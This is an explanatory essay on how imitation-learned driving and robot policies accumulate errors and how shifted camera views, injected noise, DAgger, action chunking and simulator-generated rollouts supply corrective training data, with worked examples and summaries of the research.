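# How Simulated Self-Generated Data Teaches Imitation-Trained Policies to Correct Their Mistakes

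## What is a corrective action, and why do expert demonstrations leave it out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying recordings of someone who does it well. Engineers have used it to steer vehicles since the late 1980s, and now also use it for drones and robots. Its main weakness appears when the system makes a small mistake. For example, a car that has learned to steer from many hours of good lane-keeping might steer slightly wrong on its first drive alone and drift 0.5 m to the right of the lane centre. A human would steer gently left. But the people who made the recordings never strayed that far, so the car has no example of steering back from there, and its next action is close to a guess.

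A corrective action, such as easing the wheel to the left after a car drifts right, brings a system back from an error or disturbance to a state from which the task can continue safely.

### Copying the expert, then driving alone

The car's policy is the rule it has learned for turning camera images into a steering angle. An expert demonstration is a recording of a skilled driver, stored as pairs of a situation and the action the driver took in it. The expert can also be a hand-written controller or a previously trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

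Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn such recordings into a policy. It treats the pairs as ordinary labelled examples, much as one would train a program to recognise handwriting. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

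Here π is the policy, sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the expert did in it, N is the number of pairs, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's (for steering, typically the squared difference). Every sᵢ in the sum comes from the expert's driving. If no recording shows a car half a metre to the right, the sum has no term for that situation, and training does not directly teach the policy the correct action there. The policy will still return a steering angle by extrapolating from the recorded situations, and that angle will sometimes be correct.

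A driving policy's actions affect its later inputs, because bad steering changes the next camera image in a way that a spam filter's mistake on one email does not change the next email. A car travelling at 20 m/s with its heading half a degree off drifts sideways at about 17 cm per second and is 0.5 m off centre after three seconds, even if no single steering command was far wrong. Researchers use the term covariate shift for the resulting mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. The policy is less reliable in unfamiliar situations, so its next error is more likely or larger, which takes the car even further from the situations in the training data. This is called compounding error, and in the worst case it grows with the square of the length of the drive.

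Testing the policy on recordings reveals none of this. In such an open-loop test, the policy proposes a steering angle for each recorded image and the tester compares it with the human's, but the next image comes from the human's drive whatever the policy proposed. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action determines what it observes next. A single closed-loop run is called a rollout.

A rollout can take place on a road or in a simulator, and the simulator can be simple. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA built one from recorded video. The simulator shows the network a frame, uses the network's steering command and a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate the car's new position, and warps the next frame to look as if a camera had filmed it from there. It then repeats the cycle with the warped frame. When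 the virtual car strays more than a metre from the centre, the simulator counts one human intervention and puts the car back. Each intervention counts as an assumed six seconds of human driving, so ten of them in a 600-second test give a score of 90% autonomy.

A score like this is close to a reward in reinforcement learning, a number that rates what happened and that a policy learns to raise by trial and error. For the drifting car, a reward might subtract points for every moment spent off centre. But the NVIDIA team used its simulator only to grade finished networks, not to train them.

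### Why more good driving fills the gap slowly

Recording more expert driving adds few recoveries to copy, as some rough arithmetic shows. By March 2016 the NVIDIA team had about 72 hours of driving, which is 2.6 million images at ten per second. Suppose the driver's position in the lane varies around the centre along a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 25 cm, which is sloppy driving, about 59,000 of those images show the car half a metre or more to the right of centre. At 15 cm the number falls to about 1,100, and at 10 cm the expected number is less than one. These standard deviations are invented for illustration, and real variation is messier than a bell curve. Real deviations also last for several consecutive images, so there are even fewer separate recoveries than images. Still, the better the expert, the fewer recoveries there are, and doubling the hours of driving only doubles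 that small number.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a steering policy for a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and a large enough error makes the kart fall off. With behaviour cloning, training on more laps from the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the learned player often got stuck right up against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

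In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) saw the same thing happen with a real drone in a forest. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of their recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller got closer to trees than any pilot had, and needed hard turns that the data did not contain.

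Training on recordings of worse drivers would be a poor fix, because behaviour cloning would copy the drifting that came before each recovery as well as the recovery itself.

### Faking the error: shifted cameras and injected noise

People noticed the problem almost as soon as they tried to clone driving. ALVINN, the Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network, was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* reports that Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 computer-drawn road images that placed the vehicle at many positions and angles. Each image was labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. He already warned that training on a live driver would fail unless the training data also showed how to return to the centre after a mistake.

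When Pomerleau did move to live training, he simulated the mistakes. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a network that learned in about five minutes while a person drove. Software shifted every camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m, and Pomerleau adjusted the steering label to allow for each shift. The half-metre drift in our example equals two of these steps, so the network received an example of steering back from there that no driver had demonstrated.

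NVIDIA's 2016 system, later known as PilotNet, used much the same method with better equipment. It had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the outer two recorded off-centre views. Software generated the shifts in between, as well as rotated views, by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. Bojarski and colleagues labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds. They drew the size of the shifts from a bell curve twice as wide as the one they had measured in human drivers, so the training data included more of the large deviations that good drivers rarely make. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads.

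The 2016 results don't show how much of that came from the shifted views, because they include no comparison without them. Other work offers some evidence. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that early networks that learned only from well-aligned images could not recover once the car had left the centre. In *Sim4CV* (2017), a simulator study, a network trained without shifted views failed on every test track as small deviations added up. Variety also seemed to matter more than the number of views in that study, since a network trained with randomly chosen shifts did slightly better than one trained with fixed shifts and twice as many synthetic views.

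The method teaches a network to undo only the range of errors that the engineers chose to simulate, so they have to guess in advance what will go wrong. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), for example, used shifts of up to one metre and rotations of up to five degrees. A shifted image can represent a car in the wrong place, but not one that has braked too late behind a lorry.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, found that a three-camera setup was not robust enough, so they also had a program add a slowly growing error to the steering while a person drove. In one recorded case, the car drifts right for about a second, then the driver reacts and steers against the drift for another second and a half, bringing the car back on course. The policy was trained only on the driver's signal, not the added error, so it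 learned to recover without also learning to veer off. However, the disturbances were still invented by an engineer.

Demonstrations can also include recoveries by accident. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) deliberately uses no synthetic recovery data to train its policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. But the demonstration drives start from random positions, so the recordings include some off-centre situations anyway. This makes it harder to tell what a policy can do without them.

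### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011, based on the idea that running a policy is the better way to learn about its mistakes. Training begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches. DAgger adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert may take over some steps at random, because a very poor policy spends time in situations that a better one would never reach.

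If the car in our example tends to drift right, its rollouts will contain many images from 0.5 m to the right, and the expert will label each of them "steer left". If it tends to brake late, the rollouts will include that too, so nobody has to predict the errors. In the kart game, Ross and colleagues added one lap of training data per round. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and did not fall at all after fifteen, while a policy trained by behaviour cloning on the same amount of data kept falling. The Mario player learned to free itself from obstacles because its training data now included labelled examples of being stuck.

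DAgger needs the half-trained policy to be in control, since otherwise it would not reach the situations its errors lead to. Those errors are harmless in a game but can be dangerous on a road. The drone team had three difficulties with this approach, and each would be worse in a car. The pilot's stick was not connected to the drone, so he could not feel the effect of his commands and tended to turn too hard. He also reacted late to what the drone did, so the team eventually had him label video replayed at a third of its speed. And when the drone was about to crash, he had to take over, which cut off the data at the point where corrections matter most.

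*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem in driving. When control switches at random between human and policy, the steering feels delayed, so people overcorrect. In simulated tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the policy drove a growing share of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the human's labels had got worse, but did not test this separately. Their variant lets the policy drive until the human judges the situation unsafe and takes the wheel to bring the car back, and it records only the human's driving. This gave fewer collisions and road departures for the same number of labels. However, it depends on a human who can spot danger and react in time, and the policy still has to make mistakes before the human can correct them. For the trial on a real car, Kelly and colleagues used a safety driver, a second person at an extra steering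 wheel, and obstacles that existed only in software.

Labelling every visited state also demands substantial expert effort, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), and Rahmani and colleagues consider repeated expert queries expensive and hard to scale even inside a simulator. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) attributes DAgger's limited scale to manual labelling. According to the review in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), DAgger, its successors and methods that inject noise all need extra driving, plus an expert or some other reference for the correct action.

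In simulation, a policy can make mistakes safely, and sometimes no human is needed to correct them. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a robot navigation system, the policy runs in simulation until it leaves the demonstrated path. A route-planning program then steers it back, and only this return goes into the training data. On a real robot, a human operator would have to do the planner's job. Other methods use no planner and take the training target, the action the policy should learn, from a recorded path or a reward.

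### The coverage explanation

Self-generated data is training data that comes from a policy's own rollouts, here in a simulator. The usual explanation for why it improves an imitation-trained policy, called the coverage explanation, is that it contains situations, and corrective actions in those situations, that the expert demonstrations lack. This explanation makes three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

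- **The policy reaches new situations.** Its errors in the simulator must take it to places that the demonstrations do not cover, and they must be places it would also reach in real use. If the simulated car drifts left and the real one drifts right, the new data covers the wrong gap.
- **It receives good training targets there.** Being 0.5 m to the right teaches nothing by itself. Something has to supply "steer gently left", and a source that supplies "carry on" or "swerve" will teach that just as readily.
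- **This is what improves its behaviour.** Training in a simulator usually changes other things at the same time, such as the amount of training or the goal that the policy optimises. A car might leave its lane less often afterwards simply because it holds the centre better and seldom gets 0.5 m off. To find out whether it has learned the correction, someone has to put it there and see whether it steers back.

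## How fast do errors grow without corrective data, and what kind of data stops them?

The coverage explanation matters most if small errors grow quickly when the training data doesn't include examples of correcting them. Theoretical results range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on the assumptions about the actions, the system and the expert.

### What one slip can cost

The classic result concerns a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). Let ε be the policy's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Ross and colleagues, crediting an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell, state that behaviour cloning's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

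1. Start the policy and the expert in the same situation. While they choose the same actions they meet the same situations, so until its first slip the policy errs no more often than it does on the expert's data.
2. Add up the chances of a slip over all T steps. The chance of at least one slip is at most Tε.
3. After a slip, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and ε puts no limit on how badly it acts there. At worst it pays the full cost at every step, which comes to T at most.
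4. Multiply the chance by the cost: Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a slip is at most 0.2 and the damage from a slip is at most 200, so the bound is 40. A policy can reach this bound if it makes all its errors at the first step, so that one run in five goes wrong immediately and never recovers. If the same errors are spread evenly over the run, the worst case is about 19. Either way, doubling the task length roughly quadruples the damage.

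In DAgger, an expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that if the policy's error rate in those situations is ε, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof uses runs in which the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes only who acts at that step. The policy disagrees with the expert there with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u because the expert takes over immediately. Going from an all-expert run to an all-policy run takes T such moves, so the total added is at most uTε. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.2 instead of 40.

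The size of u depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake, so expert labels limit error growth only where recovery is possible. A driver whose car is half a metre off centre can steer back within a couple of seconds, so u is small. If the policy has braked so late that a crash is unavoidable, even the expert incurs loss for the rest of the run. Then u can be as large as T, which makes uTε no better than T²ε.

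Comparing 40 with 0.2 also somewhat overstates the benefit of the labels, because ε is a different error rate in each bound. The situations a half-trained policy gets into may be harder to label and learn than the expert's. DAgger's guarantee allows for this by defining ε as the error of the best single policy on all the data collected. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies trained so far does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant. But ε may be large if no policy of the chosen kind can copy the expert both on and off the usual path. The number of rounds is also a worst case, and the kart game needed fifteen rather than hundreds.

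### Why longer tasks need not be harder

The derivation of T²ε adds up the chances of a slip at each step, which can badly overstate the chance of slipping at all. If a policy copies the expert perfectly in 999 of 1,000 runs and disagrees with it at every step of the other, ε is 0.001 and the bound is still 40. But only one run in 1,000 goes wrong, so the extra cost is at most 0.001 × 200 = 0.2.

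Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make use of this slack. They train a policy that gives a probability to each possible action, and they minimise the log-loss, which is the sum of log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, this measures how probable the policy makes the whole demonstration, so training fits entire runs and not just separate steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

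8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the maximum total reward for a run. The formula does not include the length of the task.

The result requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation and that its policy be among those the learner can choose. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise the number of possible policies grows with T. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than with its square. For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.014R, which is 2.8 for a 200-step task with a reward at every step and 5.6 for a 400-step one.

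Foster and colleagues also prove that expert labels on the learner's own runs cannot improve on this linear growth in general. Their counterexample has only two situations and two actions, and its expert recovers easily from any mistake. DAgger keeps an advantage when the learner fits a separate policy for every step, which is rare in practice. When the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T, and expert labels don't prevent this in general.

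So T²ε alone is a weak reason to believe that a policy needs corrective data, because it describes what can happen when we know only the policy's average error. However, it is a strong assumption that the learner could represent the expert exactly. A human driver, for example, uses mirrors, memory and a feel for the road that a camera-based network does not have. Foster and colleagues say that their result may not account for such mismatches, and they expect learning from expert labels online to have real benefits in practice.

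### Why continuous actions can be much worse

The argument about whole runs also requires the policy to match the expert exactly. That is reasonable when the choice is whether to brake, but with a steering angle, 2.31 degrees instead of 2.30 already counts as a slip. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple learning problem in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the expected rate of exact mismatches stays at 100%. Since a policy with continuous actions slips at practically every step, what matters is whether small slips grow.

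That depends partly on the system being controlled. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs of it satisfy

gap after t steps ≤ C · ρᵗ · (gap at the start) + C · Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between the actions at step k)

with the sum running over steps k = 1 to t. Both parts fade with time. A difference in the starting positions shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step, apart from the constant C, and so does the effect of any difference in the actions. A marble in a bowl behaves like this, and a broom balanced on a palm does not.

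A system is open-loop stable if it has this property without anyone reacting to it, and closed-loop stable under the expert if it has it while the expert is in control. A car in its lane is closed-loop stable under a good driver, who soon corrects a half-metre offset. It is not open-loop stable, because two cars that start half a metre apart on a straight road and receive identical steering commands will stay half a metre apart.

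Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of systems, with smooth and predictable experts, in which small errors can grow even though the systems are stable in both senses. A learner can copy the demonstrations accurately, yet on at least one system in the family, its error when it acts for itself is larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, up to a cap. This holds for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, even if it is given the reward, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, has no memory and is either deterministic or adds noise that does not depend on the situation.

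An error of 1 mm that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps and more than 17 m after 200. More accurate copying hardly helps, because halving the initial error delays the growth by only about 14 steps.

The proof works by giving the learner two systems that it cannot tell apart. Simchowitz and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simplified case, to which I have added numbers only for illustration:

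- In system A, an offset grows by 5% at each step and stays on the same side.
- In system B, an offset also grows by 5% at each step, but switches sides every time.

Suppose the policy responds to an offset x with an action kx. Each step then multiplies the offset by 1.05 + k in system A and by −1.05 + k in system B. Setting k = −1.05 removes the offset in one step in A but more than doubles its size at every step in B. With k = 0, the offset grows 5% per step in both systems, and any other k makes it grow faster in one of them. The demonstrations don't help in choosing k, because the expert never has an offset to correct.

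This simplified case is unstable if left alone, but both systems in the actual proof are stable. A learner could keep either of them steady by doing nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert's actions in the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that does copy those actions makes one of the two systems unstable in a direction that the demonstrations never show.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, meaning how the system responds to each action. If it knew them, it could discard every policy that makes the system unstable, although the search might take a lot of computation. A simulator can supply the dynamics even when no expert is available to label data, and one rollout that starts with an offset is enough to tell A from B. But the simulator has to match the real system's response, because training in a simulator of A would favour k = −1.05, which is a very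 bad choice in B.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a harsher result for the wider class of systems that are stable only while the expert is in control. In the worst case, the error doubles at every step, again up to a cap, and a learner with only ordinary demonstrations can't avoid this, whatever policy it chooses. Steering belongs to this class, but its errors don't necessarily double at every step, because the theorem shows only that such worst-case systems exist, not that they are common.

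Experimental evidence for exponential error growth is mixed. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on one of their constructed systems, the error during rollouts rose even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy. But Foster and colleagues tested Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, with rewards scaled so that longer runs could not earn more, and found that the gap between policy and expert did not grow with the length of the run. I think exponential growth is a real possibility that has to be checked for each system.

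### Must the data come from the policy's own mistakes?

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. The result doesn't require the policy to produce that spread. Something else could knock the expert off course, as when Codevilla and colleagues had a program disturb the steering while a person drove.

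Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a precise procedure for this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. At each step, the expert chooses an action, a program adds a small random disturbance, and the system carries out the disturbed action. The dataset records the expert's original action. The learner trains once on a mixture of these noisy runs and clean ones, and collecting the data never requires running the learned policy.

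Zhang and colleagues prove that with a half-and-half mixture the policy's total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most proportional to

(T / σ²) · (squared error on the training distribution)

where σ is the size of the disturbances. So the penalty for a longer task is linear, even in systems that are unstable without the expert. The proof requires the expert to keep the system stable, and it requires the policies and the dynamics to be smooth, which rules out some systems with abrupt changes. The disturbances must also stay below a limit set by that smoothness.

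Random noise can produce this corrective data because, like a policy's errors, it affects the system only through actions. The noise therefore pushes the system in the same directions as the policy's errors would. It pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow most, so those directions get the most corrective examples. The data need not cover every possible situation.

Recording the expert's undisturbed actions and including clean runs both matter. When Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed actions instead, the results were catastrophic at high noise levels. The recipe includes clean runs because noisy data can miss the expert's normal path. For example, if an expert moves straight to a target and stays there, noisy runs with disturbances in many dimensions almost always end up some distance from the target. These runs show how to return to the target but not what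 to do once there.

Zhang and colleagues compared the recipe with DAgger and DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017). DART also disturbs the expert, but it works in rounds and shapes the noise to match the errors of the policy trained so far. The tests used two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner with two legs) and Humanoid, and the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted up to 300 steps. Every method received the same number of training runs, which DAgger and DART split over five rounds.

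On HalfCheetah, simple noise that was large enough greatly improved on behaviour cloning and roughly matched both DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, simple noise worked reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor rollouts by the half-trained policy in DAgger and overly aggressive shaping of the noise in DART. They left the error bars off the Humanoid plot, so I would not rely much on that ranking.

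These results are evidence against a strong version of the coverage explanation, in which only data from the policy's own mistakes can stop errors from growing. They fit a weaker version well, since noise helps by adding situations and corrections that clean demonstrations lack. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated rounds of expert feedback would add to the benefit of noise.

Running the policy itself may reveal errors that random noise misses. The theorem is about a policy that already follows the expert closely, and independent disturbances also mostly stay close to the expert's path. Suppose a driver removes a tenth of the car's offset at every step while random nudges with a standard deviation of 5 cm push it left or right. The offset then has a standard deviation of about 11 cm, and the car is half a metre to the right only about once in 150,000 steps. But a steady push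 of 5 cm to the right at every step takes the car to half a metre and keeps it there. A policy with a consistent bias can therefore spend much of its time where random noise almost never goes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bias of that size would normally show up as a large training error and make the bound useless.

Noise injection also needs an expert in control while the disturbances happen. This is easy when the expert is a program in a simulator, but on a public road it means deliberately disturbing a driver's steering.

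### Acting without looking

Zhang and colleagues analyse action chunking, another remedy that adds no corrective data. In this method, which is common in robotics, a policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the system again. If the system is open-loop stable, small deviations fade by themselves during the sequence, and the policy has fewer chances to make them worse by reacting to them. They prove that with long enough sequences, the deviation from the expert's path stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in some simulated version of the system, which need not be accurate.

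Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. In a simulated tool-hanging task with this kind of control, executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance. By the same reasoning, the theorem does not apply to a policy that sets a car's steering angle directly.

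Action chunking matters for the coverage explanation because it can reduce a policy's compounding error without teaching it any corrections. Researchers also disagree about why chunking works. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that in robot manipulation, chunking mostly makes up for the policy's lack of memory. A person demonstrating a task might pause for ten steps before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may wait forever. Carrying out a long sequence of actions gets it past the pause.

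Zeng and colleagues tested whether chunking, in which a policy carries out several actions before taking a new observation, helps mainly by limiting compounding error. They plotted the policy's success rate against the number of actions it carries out between observations, which they call the success-horizon curve. If the hypothesis is right, other remedies for compounding error should make chunking less necessary, and the curve's peak should move towards one action at a time.

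Noise injection was tested as one remedy. In a simulator, a scripted expert picked up a table leg and screwed it into a table top, with deliberate pauses and repeated movements to mimic a human. Some noise settings raised the success rate, both for policies that took a new observation after every action and for those that carried out eight or more actions between observations. But the curve of success rate against sequence length showed no clear shift towards shorter sequences.

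Zeng and colleagues do not treat this as a clean test, because the disturbances could bias it in either direction. A disturbance could push the robot back to an earlier stage of the task after the script had moved on, so that similar situations were paired with different actions, which may favour long sequences. The noise also made each training sequence inconsistent, because the later actions responded to disturbed situations that the earlier recorded actions would not have produced. This mostly hurts policies that carry out long sequences, so it favours short ones. The script's pauses also violate the assumption in Zhang and colleagues' theorem that the expert responds only to the current situation.

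Other tests on the same task also support the memory explanation. When the script had no pauses or other hidden habits, policies trained on 200 demonstrations did best when they looked again after every action. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on this simpler expert did best when they took four actions before looking again, which suggests that compounding error matters more when data is scarce. Zeng and colleagues think scarce data may also explain the tool-hanging result, where Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations. Another possible explanation they give is that the expert in that task succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could have made its behaviour look as if it depended on the past.

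They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, adding 40 expert corrections per round from the points where the policy had begun to fail. This mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. But when the expert had hidden habits, the policy still kept lining up the table leg without ever inserting it. The corrections came from the same expert, with the same pauses and repetitions, so the policy could not learn from them when to stop.

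## If no expert showed the correction, where does the right action come from?

A simulator can start the drifting car half a metre to the right of the lane centre and test two steering commands. Steering slightly left brings the car to 40 cm from the centre a moment later, while steering slightly right takes it to 60 cm. The simulator computes these outcomes but not which command is correct. A person would choose left because they already know that cars belong in the middle of the lane, and a training program needs a source for that knowledge too.

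*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, defines a driving simulator as having two separate parts. A state generator produces the next camera image and vehicle position, and an "Action Ground Truth Source" supplies the action that the policy should take. Similarly, a rollout can show the difference between systems A and B above, but somebody still has to decide that offsets are bad.

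### Going back to the recorded path

The easiest source of target actions is the recording. If the simulated drive starts from a real one, the recording contains the human driver's position at every later moment, and the target can be whatever action brings the car back to where the human was.

In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, the model predicts the car's path for the next six seconds, the simulator moves the car along the first part of that path, and the model predicts again from the car's new position. Training compares each new prediction with the human's original path, so when the car is half a metre to the right of that path, the model gets the smallest error by predicting a return to it. On the nuScenes driving recordings, with a new prediction every half second, this cut the off-road rate from 5.7% to 1.9% and the collision rate from 4.0% to 3.1%.

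In the nuScenes test, the car trained on such targets broke the limit on jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) in 0.10% of cases, compared with 0.44% after ordinary training. The targets could have taught it to swerve, because the recorded path is already half a metre away at the first moment. The proposed explanation is that the car drifts less, so its corrections stay small. The result is reassuring about small errors but is weak evidence about a car that has strayed a long way.

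Goff and colleagues train a separate network, the Plan Model, to produce the targets. It receives the recent past of the simulated drive and one second of the real recording from a few seconds further on, and it predicts a path that joins the two. They call the pull towards the recording "recovery pressure", and the network shows it only when given that future segment. Good drivers rarely recover from errors, but they often move sideways on purpose, for instance to change lanes, so a network that is given the destination probably has plenty of examples to learn from. The driving policy never receives the future segment and works from camera images alone.

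One test forced the car half a metre off its line over five seconds before letting the model bring it back. On average over 1,500 simulated drives, the generated images showed a smaller shift than the commanded half metre. A target action calculated for a half-metre shift may therefore be paired with an image that shows a smaller one.

Using the recording this way assumes that the recorded path is still a good one to follow. That is nearly always true for a car half a metre to one side. But if the policy reaches a junction three seconds later than the human did, the light may have turned red, and the recorded path still goes straight through. Under log replay, other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does, so the gap the human drove into may have closed. CAT-K and *RoaD* (2025), two fine-tuning methods, limit this problem by keeping the simulated drive close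 to the recording.

Another option is to let the simulation stray but give its targets less weight. Elliker, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction*, did this for trains in Belgium. Their "expert" is simply the historical record of train movements. Every 30 seconds of simulated time, the policy moves each train forward by zero, one or two stations. The target is the move that brings the train closest to where the real train was at the next time step: wait if it is level or ahead, move one station if it is one behind, and move two if it is further behind than that. Each target then gets the weight

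1 / (1 + α·ψ^β)

where ψ is the number of stations between the simulated train and that real position, and α and β are settings that the researchers tune. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, a target counts fully at distance 0, half at distance 1 and a tenth at distance 3.

For their largest network, the average error in predicted delay was 56.2 seconds with behaviour cloning and 52.2 seconds with this method. A smaller network improved less, from 59.1 to 57.8 seconds. Cloned policies also tended to leave trains standing at a station indefinitely. Elliker and colleagues had to patch this by hand, but the new method didn't need the patch. The comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from stopping compounding error. With the large network, the advantage over cloning grows from about 2 seconds for arrivals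 in the next five minutes to about 5 seconds for those 20 minutes away, but as a share of the error it shrinks from 8% in the first ten minutes to 5% at half an hour.

### Scoring the outcome

A reward, which the policy learns to raise by trial and error, requires no path to return to. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the total score of a drive, called the return, as

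R = Σ γᵗ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An invented example shows how this can produce a correction that nobody demonstrated. The car starts 0.5 m to the right of centre and makes one decision per second for four seconds. Steering moves it 0.25 m to the side, and holding the wheel keeps it where it is. Each second, it loses one point per metre of offset, plus 0.3 points if it steered. If its offset reaches 1 m, it has left the lane, so it loses another 10 points and the run ends. With γ = 0.9, three plans score as follows.

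| Plan | Offset after each second (m) | Reward each second | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left twice, then hold | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | −0.55, −0.30, 0, 0 | −0.82 |
| Hold throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | −1.72 |
| Keep steering right | 0.75, 1.00 | −1.05, −11.30 | −11.22 |

Steering left is slightly worse than holding in the first second, and it wins only because the return includes the seconds that follow.

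Suppose the imitation-trained policy, which has no example to follow, holds in 80% of runs and tries each of the other plans in 10%. Its average return is −2.58. A common training rule makes a plan more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. At first, both holding and steering left become more likely, because the runs that went out of the lane lower the average. Once the policy has mostly stopped steering right, the average rises to about −1.62. Holding now scores below average, and only steering left continues to become more likely.

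This works only if the policy sometimes tries steering left, because otherwise the return for that plan never enters the calculation. The simulator must also get the consequences right, and the reward must weigh them correctly. If the penalty for steering rose from 0.3 to 1 point, the return for steering left would fall to −2.15. Over a run this short, the policy would then learn to stay half a metre off centre.

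In practice, driving rewards usually combine terms for collisions, leaving the road, time to a possible collision, progress and smoothness. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules like these often miss whether a lane change looks natural or whether a car gave way at the right moment. Some developers therefore train a second network to score drives, or skip the score and train the policy on pairs of drives in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The policy learns little from a pair if neither drive shows a good correction.

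Trial and error can also take a great many simulated drives. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) replaces much of it with calculation. It first learns how the car responds to commands, then uses recorded traffic to calculate the value of each available action, much like the returns in the table. These values become the targets for ordinary supervised training of the camera-based policy. The method assumes that the rest of the traffic runs on rails, unaffected by what the car does. GIGAFLOW, a driving policy trained entirely in simulated traffic, learns from a reward without any demonstrations.

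### Asking a program that can see everything

In a simulator, a planning program can read the exact position and speed of every road user. Researchers call this planner privileged because the policy it teaches has only camera images or other sensor data. The planner can replace the human expert in DAgger and label as many situations as needed.

*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared targets from a planner of this kind with targets based on human recordings. It moved the car up to 2 m sideways and 20 m along the road from where the human had been, and rendered what the car's cameras would see from there. For the human-based targets, a program searched a large collection of real drives for one that started at a similar speed and heading and ended where the recorded car did. The rule-based planner instead worked out its own path from the new position. The planner's driving is less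 human-like and sometimes less realistic, but its targets helped the trained policies more.

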